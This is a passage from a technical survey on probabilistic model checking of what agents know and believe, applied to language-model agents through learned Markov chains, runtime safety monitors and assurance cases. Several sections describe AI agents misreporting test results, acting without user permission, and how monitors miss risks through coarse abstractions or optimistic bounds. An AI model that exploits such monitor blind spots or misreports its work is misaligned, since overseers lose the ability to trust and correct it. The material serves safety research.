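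This was easy because the blade has only two conditions. In general, the hidden part of the model can be any probabilistic finite automaton, with the orders as its letters. Fu and colleagues used these automata in their proof about schedulers, where the letters were an agent's actions. Here the letters are observations, and nobody chooses them. The proof has three steps:

1. Each global state consists of a state of the automaton and the latest letter. The agent sees only the letter.
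2. The system draws each letter at random from the N available, whatever state the automaton is in. Every string of m letters therefore has probability 1/Nᵐ, and the letters give the agent no evidence about the hidden state except through their effect on it.
3. When the agent conditions on its history, the factor 1/Nᵐ cancels. Its probability that the automaton is in an accepting state is then exactly the probability that the automaton accepts that string.

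If the automaton does not start in an accepting state, the agent's probability can exceed c exactly when the automaton accepts some string with probability above c. No algorithm can decide this for every automaton. A program that tries longer and longer strings will find a suitable one if it exists, but will otherwise run forever. According to van der Meyden and Patra, the smallest automata for which the literature directly states this result have 25 states, so undecidability does not require enormous models.

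### With a clock but no memory

Checking is easier when the agent has no memory, but it can still be hard. Suppose an agent sees only a clock. Its probability for a fact at tick t is computed from the t-th power of the transition matrix. These probabilities follow a *linear recurrence*, in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of earlier terms, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The *Skolem problem* is to decide whether a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. Mathematicians had been trying to solve it since the 1930s, and it was still open when van der Meyden and Patra wrote in 2015. A checker that could always decide whether the agent's probability ever equals a given number c would solve it.

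Most thresholds are easy to check. A blind supervisor's probability that the machine has finished rises towards 0.875. A checker can find out whether it ever exceeds 0.9 by examining only the early ticks, because all later values stay close to 0.875. A threshold is hard to check when it equals a limit that the values approach irregularly, sometimes from above and sometimes from below. Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko used this idea in 2006 to give an algorithm for a related logic. The algorithm excludes some thresholds, but the user can make the total size of the excluded set as small as they like.

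Richer formulas are undecidable even with a clock. Van der Meyden and Patra constructed a four-state chain in which a blind agent's probabilities at tick n can be combined into the two numbers (1/2)ⁿ and n(1/2)ⁿ. If a formula may multiply probabilities from different ticks, these numbers can encode any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Take a² − 2b² − 1 = 0. Writing x(n) for the first number and w(n) for the second, the formula states that there are ticks a and b with

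w(a)²x(b)² − 2w(b)²x(a)² − x(a)²x(b)² = 0

Every term contains the same power of 1/2, which cancels and leaves the original equation. One solution is a = 3 and b = 2. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has a whole-number solution, so no algorithm can check all such formulas, even on this one small chain.

Products like these come up in ordinary requirements. A conditional probability is a ratio, and clearing the denominators from a sum of two ratios multiplies probabilities. Secrecy requirements also compare probabilities from different ticks. A designer who needs only a single comparison at a known tick can avoid the problem.

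### A restriction that restores an algorithm

For agents with perfect recall, simplifying the formula is unlikely to be enough, since the undecidable formula is already short. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Knowledge*, therefore also restricted the facts the agent has beliefs about. A *resource proposition* has the same value in all starting states and changes at most once in any run, like a supply that can run out but not be renewed. In the four-state machine, "finished" is a resource proposition. "Faulty" is not, because it changes twice if a machine develops a fault and then finishes. "Has ever had a fault" is one if the modeller splits the finished state in two to record whether a fault occurred.

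The second restriction is that the only degree of belief the formulas can express is that the agent is *limit-sure* of a fact, which means that the probability it assigns to the fact gets arbitrarily close to 1. For example, suppose a machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each tick and the observer sees only a clock. The observer's probability that the machine has broken is above 0.99 from tick 44 and above 0.999 from tick 66. The observer becomes limit-sure that the machine has broken but never knows it, because the machine could have survived every tick so far.

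Checking is PSPACE-complete for formulas in which all the beliefs belong to the same agent, no belief is negated, and no belief contains temporal operators. Outside the beliefs, these formulas may use all of LTL (linear temporal logic), which describes what happens along a single path. The result also covers models in which agents choose actions, where a belief has to hold for every joint strategy that fits the observations.

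The fragment can still express *diagnosability*, an important requirement for monitors that whenever a failure has occurred, the observer eventually becomes limit-sure of it. But it cannot express the requirement Huang and Kwiatkowska use to introduce their work, that the observer should eventually know of a failure with probability greater than 90%.

The requirement must also hold on every run, even one with probability zero. The earlier vibration sensor reads "high" in 90% of ticks with a fault and in 20% without one, so a faulty machine could give low readings forever. If a healthy machine develops a permanent fault with probability 0.1 per tick, the observer's probability of a fault never exceeds 1.6% on a run with only low readings, and the system fails the diagnosability test. An engineer would probably accept this sensor anyway, because such a run has probability zero.

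To check limit-sure belief, Huang and Kwiatkowska extend the method of candidate states. Tracking the candidates is not enough, because a state can remain a candidate while its probability tends to zero, as "still working" does in the example of the breaking machine. The algorithm therefore also tracks a subset of the candidates that no probability can leave. If the system can repeat a loop forever while this subset contains only states where the fact is false, some probability stays on those states and the agent never becomes limit-sure. "Still working" cannot form such a subset, because a tenth of its probability leaves at every tick.

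With n states, there are up to 3ⁿ combinations of the two sets, because each state can be outside both, in the first only, or in both. For 30 states this is about 2 × 10¹⁴. The algorithm generates combinations as needed, so it uses only polynomial space. The PSPACE result assumes that the input lists every state, so the exponential growth comes from the agent's memory and not from a short description that represents many states.

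Shortening the formula doesn't remove this difficulty. Checking a fixed LTL formula is easy even on large lists of states, but Huang and Kwiatkowska show that checking the fixed formula "eventually the agent is limit-sure that *finished* is true" is PSPACE-complete. They do this by encoding the question of whether a given automaton accepts every possible string.

### What the checker MCK achieved

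In 2011, Huang and colleagues avoided undecidability by fixing the number of ticks, d, in advance. This leaves finitely many histories, but a model with S states can have as many as Sᵈ paths of that length, so listing them is rarely practical.

The checker stores the weights for all histories together in a decision diagram. A plain decision tree tests one yes-or-no variable at each level, so a tree for 50 variables has about 10¹⁵ branching points. An ordered binary decision diagram merges identical parts of the tree. For the question "is an odd number of the variables true?", only 99 branching points remain, because at each level it matters only whether the count so far is odd or even. A *multi-terminal* diagram has numbers instead of yes and no at its ends, so it can hold probabilities. The checker adds and multiplies whole diagrams, which updates the weights for every history in one operation.

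The first test was Rivest's protocol for oblivious transfer. Alice has two secret messages and Bob wants one of them, but Alice must not learn which, and Bob must not learn the other. A trusted third party first gives Alice two random strings, then gives Bob one of them and tells him whether it is the first or the second. Bob sends Alice one bit, which determines the string she uses to disguise each message. He chooses the bit so that he can use his string to recover the message he wants. Alice cannot learn his choice from the bit because she does not know which string he holds.

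MCK verified that Bob obtains the right message, that Alice considers both choices equally likely, and that Bob considers no value of the other message more likely than another. Huang and colleagues ran the tests on a desktop computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and fitted a line to the logarithms of the running times. The times below come from the fitted lines for the first property:

| Message length | States (at least) | Knowledge only | Knowledge and probability |
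|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 5 s | 9 s |
| 20 bits | 10⁴² | 1 min | 2 min |
| 35 bits | 6 × 10⁷³ | 13 min | 23 min |

Each extra bit multiplies the number of states by 128 but the running time by only about 1.18. Adding probabilities increases the time by about three quarters.

Results for the dining cryptographers protocol were much less encouraging. As the number of cryptographers rose from three to six, the running time grew exponentially for both kinds of check, and more steeply for the one with probabilities. Huang and colleagues doubted that the diagrams had helped much here, but they expected that a better model of the protocol would allow checks with more cryptographers.

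The probabilistic check detected the leak from biased coins. With three cryptographers and coins that favour one side by 20 to 1, a cryptographer's probability for who paid can exceed 0.95 but not 0.995. This agrees with a direct calculation, which gives 20/21, or about 0.952.

The number of states in a model is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The oblivious transfer model has 10⁷³ states, but each bit of a message goes through the same few operations separately from the others, which suits a decision diagram, and the protocol ends after three ticks. A robot's supervisor might need far fewer states, but it may run for thousands of ticks, and each tick adds another set of observations to the variables in the diagram.

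### Ways to cut the cost

Decision diagrams lose no accuracy, but they are not guaranteed to be small. Their size can depend heavily on the order of the variables. A diagram that tests whether two 20-bit messages are equal has 62 nodes if it compares them bit by bit, and more than three million if it reads the whole first message before the second. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools rely on rules of thumb. For some functions, such as the middle bit of a product, every order gives a diagram of exponential size.

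Symmetry can make the model smaller when many agents behave identically. In *Analyzing Multi-agent Systems with Probabilistic Model Checking Approach*, Song, Hao and colleagues used *counter abstraction*, which records how many agents are in each local state but not which ones. They analysed a game in which up to ten players try to spread evenly over up to four actions. Ten players can choose among four actions in about a million ways, but there are only 286 possibilities if we count just how many players choose each action. With two actions, ten players need three rounds on average to spread out evenly.

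The counts no longer identify individual players, so the modeller cannot use them to check what a particular player knows. The modeller can keep that player separate and count the other nine, which gives 880 combinations. That number is still small, but the method works only if the other nine are interchangeable. Song and colleagues also avoid a separate pass for knowledge by sorting states into an agent's equivalence classes while generating them. Their tool could check only an agent's knowledge of basic facts, so it could not handle "the supervisor knows that finishing is likely".

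Abstraction merges states that differ only in details. If a machine can have three kinds of hidden fault with the same readings and the same chances of breaking down, one state can represent all three without loss. If their chances differ, the merged state needs a range of probabilities, and the checker returns bounds instead of exact values. Merging states that an agent can tell apart also makes the agent seem to know less. If the checker finds that the agent knows a basic fact in the merged model, the agent also knows it in the original, but a finding that it doesn't know the fact may be wrong.

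A bounded horizon, as in MCK, excludes events after a fixed time. For probabilities, the checker can often calculate how much this could change the result. A machine that starts out healthy has a 0.00016 probability of still running after ten ticks, so ignoring later ticks changes its probability of finishing by at most that amount. The error for a knowledge claim can't be limited this way, because a single state that first appears at tick 11 could refute the claim, however unlikely that state is.

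With sampling, the number of states hardly matters. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 random runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the model has four states or 10¹⁵. More runs are needed when an event is rare or the required precision is high. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

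Sampling is less suitable for checking knowledge, because a sampled state can refute a knowledge claim but no number of samples can prove one. If one run in a million contains a state that looks safe to the supervisor but isn't, 18,400 runs will miss it with probability 0.98. Estimating what an agent with perfect recall should believe also takes many runs, because a simple sampler keeps only those that match the agent's history. If each reading has two equally likely values, about one run in a million matches a history of 20 readings.

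These methods can't make an undecidable problem decidable in general unless they change the problem, for example by bounding the horizon, so a designer should first decide what the agent remembers and which operators the requirement needs. The table is for inputs that list every state, except where it mentions a short description.

| Model | Memory | Choice of action | Operator | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
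| Markov chain | present reading only | none | PCTL with knowledge | polynomial time |
| Markov chain, short description | present reading only | none | PCTL with knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Markov chain | clock and present reading | none | agent's probability ever equals c | at least as hard as the Skolem problem |
| Markov chain | clock and present reading | none | products of probabilities from different ticks | undecidable |
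| Markov chain | perfect recall | none | knowledge and time, no probabilities | decidable |
| Markov chain | perfect recall | none | one agent's knowledge and probability after d ticks | decidable, up to Sᵈ paths |
| Markov chain | perfect recall | none | agent's probability ever exceeds c | undecidable |
| system with actions | perfect recall | all joint strategies | one agent limit-sure of resource propositions | PSPACE-complete |
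| system with actions | present reading only | uniform, memoryless schedulers | PETL | NP-hard, in P^NP |
| system with actions | present reading for knowledge, history for actions | uniform schedulers with memory | PETL | undecidable |

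## Making a checkable model of an AI agent

The supervised machine came with a transition matrix, but an agent built on a language model does not. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly sends the language model a text, called the *context*, containing the task and a record of events so far. The language model replies with an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the program carries it out. Koohestani (2025) points out in *AgentGuard* that language models are far too large to verify exhaustively. Researchers therefore usually treat the language model as a black box and estimate the agent's transition probabilities from logs of its behaviour.

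### From logs to a transition matrix

Suppose an agent repairs software by editing the code and running the tests. When the tests pass, it either submits the fix or goes back to editing. The tests are incomplete, so a faulty fix sometimes passes them. An engineer wants to know how often the agent submits a correct fix.

The engineer first chooses which facts to track. The log shows whether the tests passed but not whether the fix is correct, so someone has to review the fixes afterwards. These facts, together with whether the agent has submitted, give five *abstract states*, each of which stands for many different situations. A program assigns every logged step to one of them and counts the moves. Suppose 440 runs give these counts:

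| From | editing | passed, correct | passed, faulty | submitted correct | submitted faulty | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| editing | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| passed, correct | 40 | 0 | 0 | 360 | 0 | 400 |
| passed, faulty | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Dividing each count by the visits in its row gives the transition matrix. By the equations for hitting probabilities, the agent then submits a correct fix with probability 0.82 from *editing*, 0.98 from *passed, correct* and 0.16 from *passed, faulty*.

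Published tools differ mainly in how they define the abstract states. With AgentGuard, the developer writes them by hand. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) builds them from the yes-or-no facts in a safety requirement. One such requirement is that a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. Its facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed, which give at most eight states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes each logged step by features such as the type of tool and the error code, and groups similar steps with a clustering algorithm.

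*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to AgentGuard, learns a tree of yes-or-no questions from the logs. At each branch, the algorithm picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about which tool the agent will use next. If half the steps lead to a test run and half to a submission, the uncertainty is one bit, and a question that separates the two groups removes all of it.

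This method can merge states that differ in risk but not in what the agent does next. In the repair example, the agent usually submits after the tests pass, whether or not the fix is correct. The answer to "is the fix correct?" would therefore remove only about 0.01 bit of uncertainty about the next action, so the algorithm would probably not select that question, even though the answer determines whether the submission does harm.

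### How many runs it takes

The *Hoeffding bound* limits the error in each estimated probability. After n independent visits to a state, the observed frequency of a move differs from its true probability by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nε²). For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this requires

n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 visits

Estimating the probability of a single outcome by sampling whole runs takes about 18,400 runs, but here each state needs that many visits. The repair agent reached *passed, faulty* only 100 times in 440 runs, so 18,400 visits would take about 81,000 runs. With 100 visits, the error can be as large as 0.14. Estimating ten probabilities with 95% confidence that all are within 0.01 of the true values takes about 30,000 visits to each state involved.

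Even an error of 0.01 can be too large when an agent takes many steps. Suppose an agent finishes at each step with probability 0.009 and fails with probability 0.001, so that it eventually fails in 10% of runs. If the estimated failure probability were too high by 0.001, at 0.002 per step, the model would predict failure in 18% of runs.

Wang and colleagues account for this effect with a sample bound that contains the square of a *conditioning number*, which measures how strongly errors in single transitions affect the hitting probabilities. For household robots, the conditioning number is between 1 and 481, and the bound gives between 530 and 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. For a self-driving car, the conditioning number is at least 10⁷, because the car stays in the same abstract state from one step to the next with a probability above 99.9%. Its square is at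 least 10¹⁴, so the bound is useless in practice for the car.

Wang and colleagues therefore accept a weaker guarantee for the car, which covers only the property being checked and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. The Hoeffding bound requires 185 runs to estimate one probability at that precision. The experiments used only 30 runs per task or traffic scenario, so by the same bound an observed frequency can be wrong by 0.25. Wang and colleagues say they were testing whether the monitor is useful with little data, not certifying the models.

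Logs also provide little information about failures that never occurred. If the true failure rate is p, n independent runs contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%.

The estimated matrix can hide this uncertainty. Suppose 30 runs contain 270 moves from *working* back to *working*, 30 to *finished* and none to *failed*. TriCEGAR uses plain frequencies, which would give failure a probability of zero. ProbGuard and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* use *Laplace smoothing*, which adds one to each count, including counts of zero. The probability of eventually failing is then 1/32, or about 3%. But 30 failure-free runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. If the requirement is a failure rate below 5%, both estimates meet it, but the data do not establish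 that the agent does. Using intervals instead of single probabilities in the matrix avoids this false precision.

All these figures assume independent runs. If an agent succeeds in 72% of its runs and the runs are independent, it succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.72⁵ = 0.19. But if it always solves 72% of the tasks and never solves the rest, that probability is 0.72 for a random task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes using a gap like this to detect hidden links between runs. If the task fully determines the outcome, 3,000 failure-free runs on the same ten tasks amount to only ten independent observations, and the failure rate on new tasks could still be about 26%.

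### Testing the model on fresh runs

More data can't fix a chain that has the wrong states. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 0.5 probability of finishing at each step, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.05. If the model has a single *working* state, most of the steps used to fit it come from hard tasks, which take ten times as long on average. The fitted chain then has a 0.09 probability of finishing at each step and predicts that 38% of tasks will end within five steps, when 60% actually do. The error comes from assuming that only the current state matters, because an agent that has already worked for a long time is probably on a hard task. Recording the task's difficulty in the state would correct it.

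An engineer can find such mistakes by fitting the chain to some of the runs and comparing its predictions with the rest. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses two tests, which detect different faults. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* checks for a large gap between the predicted and observed distributions of the time to success. The *Akaike information criterion* shows whether making the chain also depend on the previous state improves its fit to the logs enough to justify the extra parameters. On 15 sets of artificial logs in which the previous state mattered, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the chains, while the Akaike criterion rejected all of them.

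For seven agent frameworks, the predicted probabilities of success within a given number of steps differed from those in held-out runs by at most 0.053. The runs came from a controlled process, not from deployed agents, so this result shows that the method can recover a Markov chain when one exists, but it is not evidence that real agents behave like one. The study leaves raw logs from SWE-bench and τ-bench, which test agents on software and customer-service tasks, for later work.

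The probabilities in an accepted chain may still be imprecise. For one framework, the estimated probability of going directly from a state called *wait* to success was 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.153. The comparison with fresh runs has to continue after deployment, because a new prompt, tool or version of the language model can change the probabilities.

A Markov chain learned from logs is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that stands in for an opaque one. Termine's thesis extends the logic PCTL with operators for a surrogate's accuracy and trustworthiness, and gives algorithms for checking these properties.

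### The local state of a language model

To check knowledge, the engineer must also choose the agent's local state. For a language model, the obvious choice is the whole context, because the parameters are fixed during a run. If the program never shortens the context, the agent has perfect recall. The definition of knowledge in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) also assumes perfect recall.

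If the agent's local state is its whole context, the agent knows nearly everything about its own history, such as which files it opened and which test failed at step three. It may also know things that it shows no sign of having noticed. For example, if the context contains a faulty fix the agent wrote, the rest of the program and the requirements, then the fix is faulty in every global state with that context. The agent therefore "knows" that the fix is faulty even while submitting it. This is logical omniscience again, and it makes the result nearly useless for predicting what the agent will do.

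Termine proposes a narrower notion, *explicit knowledge*, which covers only what an agent can deduce from the information it is aware of when it makes the best use of its limited resources. He models deduction as a search through the states of a Markov decision process. He reports no experiments with this notion, and applying it to a language model would require estimating which deductions the model can make.

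Using the whole context also means that almost every context in a set of logs occurs only once, because two long runs rarely produce the same text. Each equivalence class in the learned model then contains a single state, so the checker finds that the agent knows every recorded fact, including the reviewer's verdict on the fix, even though the agent never saw that verdict.

The modeller can instead use a summary of the context, but then the modeller decides what the agent knows. Suppose the repair agent's local state is only the latest test result. *Passed, correct* and *passed, faulty* are in the same class, so after a pass the agent knows only that the probability of a correct submission is at least 0.16. If the agent's subjective probabilities follow the logged frequencies, it believes with probability 0.8 that the fix is correct, and its probability of submitting a correct fix is 0.82.

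Positive results are more reliable than negative ones here. If the summary contains only information from the context, the agent also knows from the full context whatever it knows from the summary, because a finer partition can only add knowledge about the same model. When the checker finds that the agent does not know something, the summary may have left out the relevant line.

An engineer can use logs to detect a summary that leaves out too much. An agent must give each action the same probability in states it cannot tell apart. But in the table of counts, the repair agent submitted 90% of the correct fixes that passed the tests and only 80% of the faulty ones. With 400 and 100 visits, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The agent probably had some sign of the fault, such as a warning in the test output, and the engineer should look for it and add it to the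 local state. Equal frequencies would not prove that the summary is complete, since an agent can have information and ignore it.

These difficulties are smaller when we model what a monitor knows. A program that receives only "tests passed" or "tests failed" has exactly those two local states, so the modeler doesn't have to guess what information it registered.

### Ascribed knowledge and internal belief

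The knowledge operator describes the information available to an agent, regardless of how the network uses it. To find out what a language model itself represents, researchers can use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. They can also question the model.

The three methods can disagree. Suppose the context contains a report of a failed test, but the agent writes that all tests passed. According to the definition of knowledge, the agent knows that a test failed. Its answer suggests that it believes otherwise or is misreporting. If a probe can recover "failed" from the network's internal activity, the network has at least processed the information, though it may not have used that information to choose its answer. If the probe finds nothing, a different probe might still succeed.

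Questioning a model cannot distinguish internal states that produce the same answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a supervisor who sees only the text of an answer, without the retrieved documents, the reasoning steps or the probabilities of the individual words. If a model gives the same answer whether it found it in a document or made it up, the two internal states are in the same class of the supervisor's partition, so the supervisor cannot know from the text that the answer has a source. An interface that also shows word probabilities gives the supervisor a finer partition, but according to the paper, the industry is moving towards showing less.

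Other questions test whether a model can reason about what others know. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses puzzles in which each character sees some of the others but not themselves. For example, three people can each see whether the other two have a mark on their forehead, and they hear that at least one person has a mark. If exactly two people have marks, nobody knows in the first round whether they have one. Both marked people work it out in the second round, and the unmarked person works it out in the third.

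A solver based on possible worlds computes the correct answers. It starts with every arrangement that fits the announcement, works out who would know their own status in each, and removes those that don't match who actually knew. The same puzzle appears in seven different stories, since a model might remember the answer to a famous version. A high score would show that a model can calculate what the characters know, but not that it keeps track of what it knows itself when it uses tools.

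### Monitors that predict failure

ProbGuard, which first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), is the study with the most detailed results. At each step, the monitor finds the agent's abstract state and uses PRISM's result for the probability that the agent will stay safe from there. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model:

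| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| halts below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| halts below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| halts below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| halts below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warns below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest halting rule prevented 38 unsafe runs in every hundred but lost 49 completed tasks. Warnings gave a much better balance. But a warning changes how the agent behaves, and the chain comes from runs without warnings, so the monitor's later estimates may be wrong. The monitor was fast enough. A PRISM calculation took 430 milliseconds on average, but computing the probabilities for all states in advance reduced the delay to below 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

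AgentGuard and TriCEGAR update a Markov decision process while the agent runs and check it with Storm. The agent's choice of tool is left open, and only the tool's result is random. Koohestani illustrates AgentGuard with RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent that has 14 tools, but the paper is a proof of concept and gives no figures for accuracy. Koohestani and colleagues tested TriCEGAR on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal runs and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but the test for balance also raised many false alarms. TriCEGAR does not yet have the step that would split abstract states that are too coarse.

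Both tools report the largest probability of success, and TriCEGAR also reports the smallest probability of failure. These two bounds are optimistic because they assume that the agent always makes the best choice among its own tools, although TriCEGAR's paper calls such bounds conservative. Suppose one of the agent's tools leads to failure with probability 0.05 and another with probability 0.6, and the agent chooses the worse one three times out of four. The agent fails with probability 0.46, but a monitor that compares the smallest probability of failure, 0.05, with a threshold of 0.1 gives no warning. A cautious monitor should use the largest probability of failure, 0.6. To predict what this agent will do, a monitor should use the observed frequencies of the agent's choices.

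### Exact checks and neural controllers

An exact check is possible when the environment already has a formal model and the agent has no memory. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state to a language model in a prompt and ask it for an action. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. Their tool follows only the states that the model's choices can reach, and Storm then computes the probability of a failure. They compared five language models of up to about 7 billion parameters with neural networks trained for each task by *reinforcement learning*, a method based on trial and error:

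| Task and failure | Language models: failure probability | Language models: reachable states | Trained network: failure probability | Trained network: reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross a frozen lake; fall into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 4 to 17 | 0.18 | 14 |
| drive a taxi; run out of fuel | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 6 to 11 | 0 | 252 |
| trade shares; go bankrupt | 0.15 for one model, 0 for three, one timed out | 48 to 691 | 0 | 130 |

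The language model that never fell into the water also never crossed the lake, because it could reach only four states and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. A safety property therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the agent does its task. Waiting for the language model took most of the time, and one language model needed more than four hours for the lake's 17 states. These language models are much weaker than current ones, so the failure rates are out of date, but the method does not depend on network size.

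*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PRISM to the text itself by treating text generation as a Markov chain. This approach needs limits on length and word choice, because ten possible continuations at each step give ten billion different texts after ten steps.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a larger system, Baidu's driving software Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control rules. The monitor uses facts such as the colour of the traffic light, the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. In simulations of seven scenarios, it checked for collisions and violations of three traffic laws. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of every violation, 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance. The shortest warning is too late to be useful, because the car's control cycle takes 0.1 seconds. A threshold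 of 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but also caused a false alarm in every safe scenario.

Checks like these usually depend on a perception system's reports, and its errors affect what an agent can know. Suppose an obstacle is present 5% of the time, and a detector misses it with probability 0.01 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1. After a clear reading, the probability of an obstacle is only about 0.0006, but the agent does not know that the path is clear, because a missed obstacle gives the same reading. A requirement about such an agent should therefore use subjective probability rather than knowledge, unless the agent has another source of information that is never wrong.

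Combining detectors helps only if they don't always fail together. If two detectors each miss a danger with probability 0.05, the probability that both miss it is 0.0025 if their errors are independent, but 0.05 if they always make the same mistakes. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper limits on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the detectors' errors are correlated. They apply the method to agents that use command lines and other tools, where a detector of personal data, for example, may fail.

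### Has anyone checked knowledge?

None of these tools evaluates a knowledge operator, and even probability is rare in this field. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, reports that ProbGuard is the only study it includes that addresses probabilistic safety. It also reports that none of the included studies applies PRISM-style checking of PCTL to the plans of language-model agents. ProbGuard uses PRISM on a chain learned from past behaviour, not on an agent's plans.

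The closest work on knowledge is *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026). In its system, a language model proposes actions and a separate *guard* allows or blocks them based on conditions about what the agents know. The paper proves that an algorithm can check these conditions if they do not refer to knowledge about knowledge. This result applies to a designed coordination system and does not establish what a deployed agent knows about its own chances of success. No published study appears to have checked a PCTLK formula, or an agent's degree of belief, on a model learned from the behaviour of a language-model agent.

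The taxi task of Gross and colleagues would be a practical place to start. The prompt gives the taxi's position and fuel level but not the passenger's location, so states that differ only in that location produce the same prompt, and the language model acts the same way in all of them. The prompt is the agent's local state, so grouping states by prompt gives the classes of states that the agent cannot tell apart. After Storm has computed the probability of running out of fuel from each state, one pass through these classes would determine what the agent knows about that probability.

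## Whether verified knowledge claims could support an assurance case

A model checker's result applies to a model, so to justify deploying a real agent, a developer also has to argue that the model fits the agent and that the checked property is the one that matters. Engineers in older safety-critical industries set out such reasoning in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They usually call it a *safety case* when the main claim is about safety.

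*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The writer of a safety case divides the top claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, analyses or proofs, often laying out the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and presents safety cases as one way to do so.

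### One claim about permission

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. Permission also suits a worked example because a designer can define it precisely.

Suppose an AI agent updates a company's payroll records and may change a record only while a manager's approval is valid. The manager can withdraw the approval, and the agent receives notice one tick later. The agent's local state is the latest message it has received. While that message is "approved", the agent changes the record with probability 0.5 at each tick and otherwise does other work. If it does other work, the manager withdraws the approval with probability 0.02.

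| Approval | Agent sees | At the next tick |
|---|---|---|
| valid | "approved" | record changed 0.50, approval withdrawn 0.01, no change 0.49 |
| withdrawn | "approved" | record changed 0.50, notice arrives 0.50 |

The claim is that the agent changes a record only when it knows that it is authorised. Formally, K(authorised) must be true in every reachable state where the agent can change a record. The check fails because both states in the table are in the same equivalence class and the approval is valid in only one of them. The checker can return the path "approved, then withdrawn" as a counterexample. The agent makes an unauthorised change with probability 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.51 = 0.0098, by the equation for hitting probabilities.

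The engineer can repair the design with a lock. Before changing the record, the agent asks the records system to lock the approval. If the approval is still valid, the system locks it, the agent sees "locked", and the manager cannot withdraw it until the agent has made the change. Otherwise the system refuses the request.

| Outcome after an approval | Without the lock | With the lock |
|---|---|---|
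| authorised change | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| unauthorised change | 0.0098 | 0 |
| no change | 0.0098 | 0.0196 |

The approval is valid in every state where the agent sees "locked", so the property now holds. The corresponding fragment of an assurance case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent changes a payroll record only when it knows that it is authorised. |
| Formal property | K(authorised) is true in every reachable state where the agent can change a record. |
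| Result | The property holds in the model with the lock. |
| Evidence that the model fits | The records system rejects any change without a lock. Tests and a code review found no way to withdraw a locked approval. The logs contain no move that the model lacks. |
| Remaining doubts | A software fault could release a lock early. The system might list the wrong manager. Someone might give the agent direct access to the database. |

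The argument depends mainly on the records system, which rejects changes made without a lock whatever the language model does. If the only safeguard were an instruction in the agent's prompt to wait for the lock, the evidence would have to come from testing the agent's behaviour. Three thousand independent test runs without a lapse would show with 95% confidence only that lapses occur in fewer than about 0.1% of runs. At 10,000 changes a day, up to about ten a day could still be made without a lock.

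### Which claims need a knowledge operator

An ordinary probabilistic checker can verify the claim about permission, even though the claim is stated in terms of knowledge. An agent's choice of action depends only on its local state, so if it can change a record in one state, it can do so in every state with the same local state. If the approval were invalid in any of those states, the agent would have a positive probability of making an unauthorised change. So "the agent never acts without knowing that it is authorised" is equivalent to "the probability of an unauthorised change is 0", provided that the model's local state includes everything that influences the agent's choice.

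When a requirement tolerates exceptions, a design can satisfy one claim but not the other. The design without the lock meets a limit of 1% on unauthorised changes, yet the agent never knows that it is authorised when it makes a change. The design meets the limit only because withdrawals are rare. It fails the knowledge formula, and the engineer can see from the failed check which message leaves the agent uncertain.

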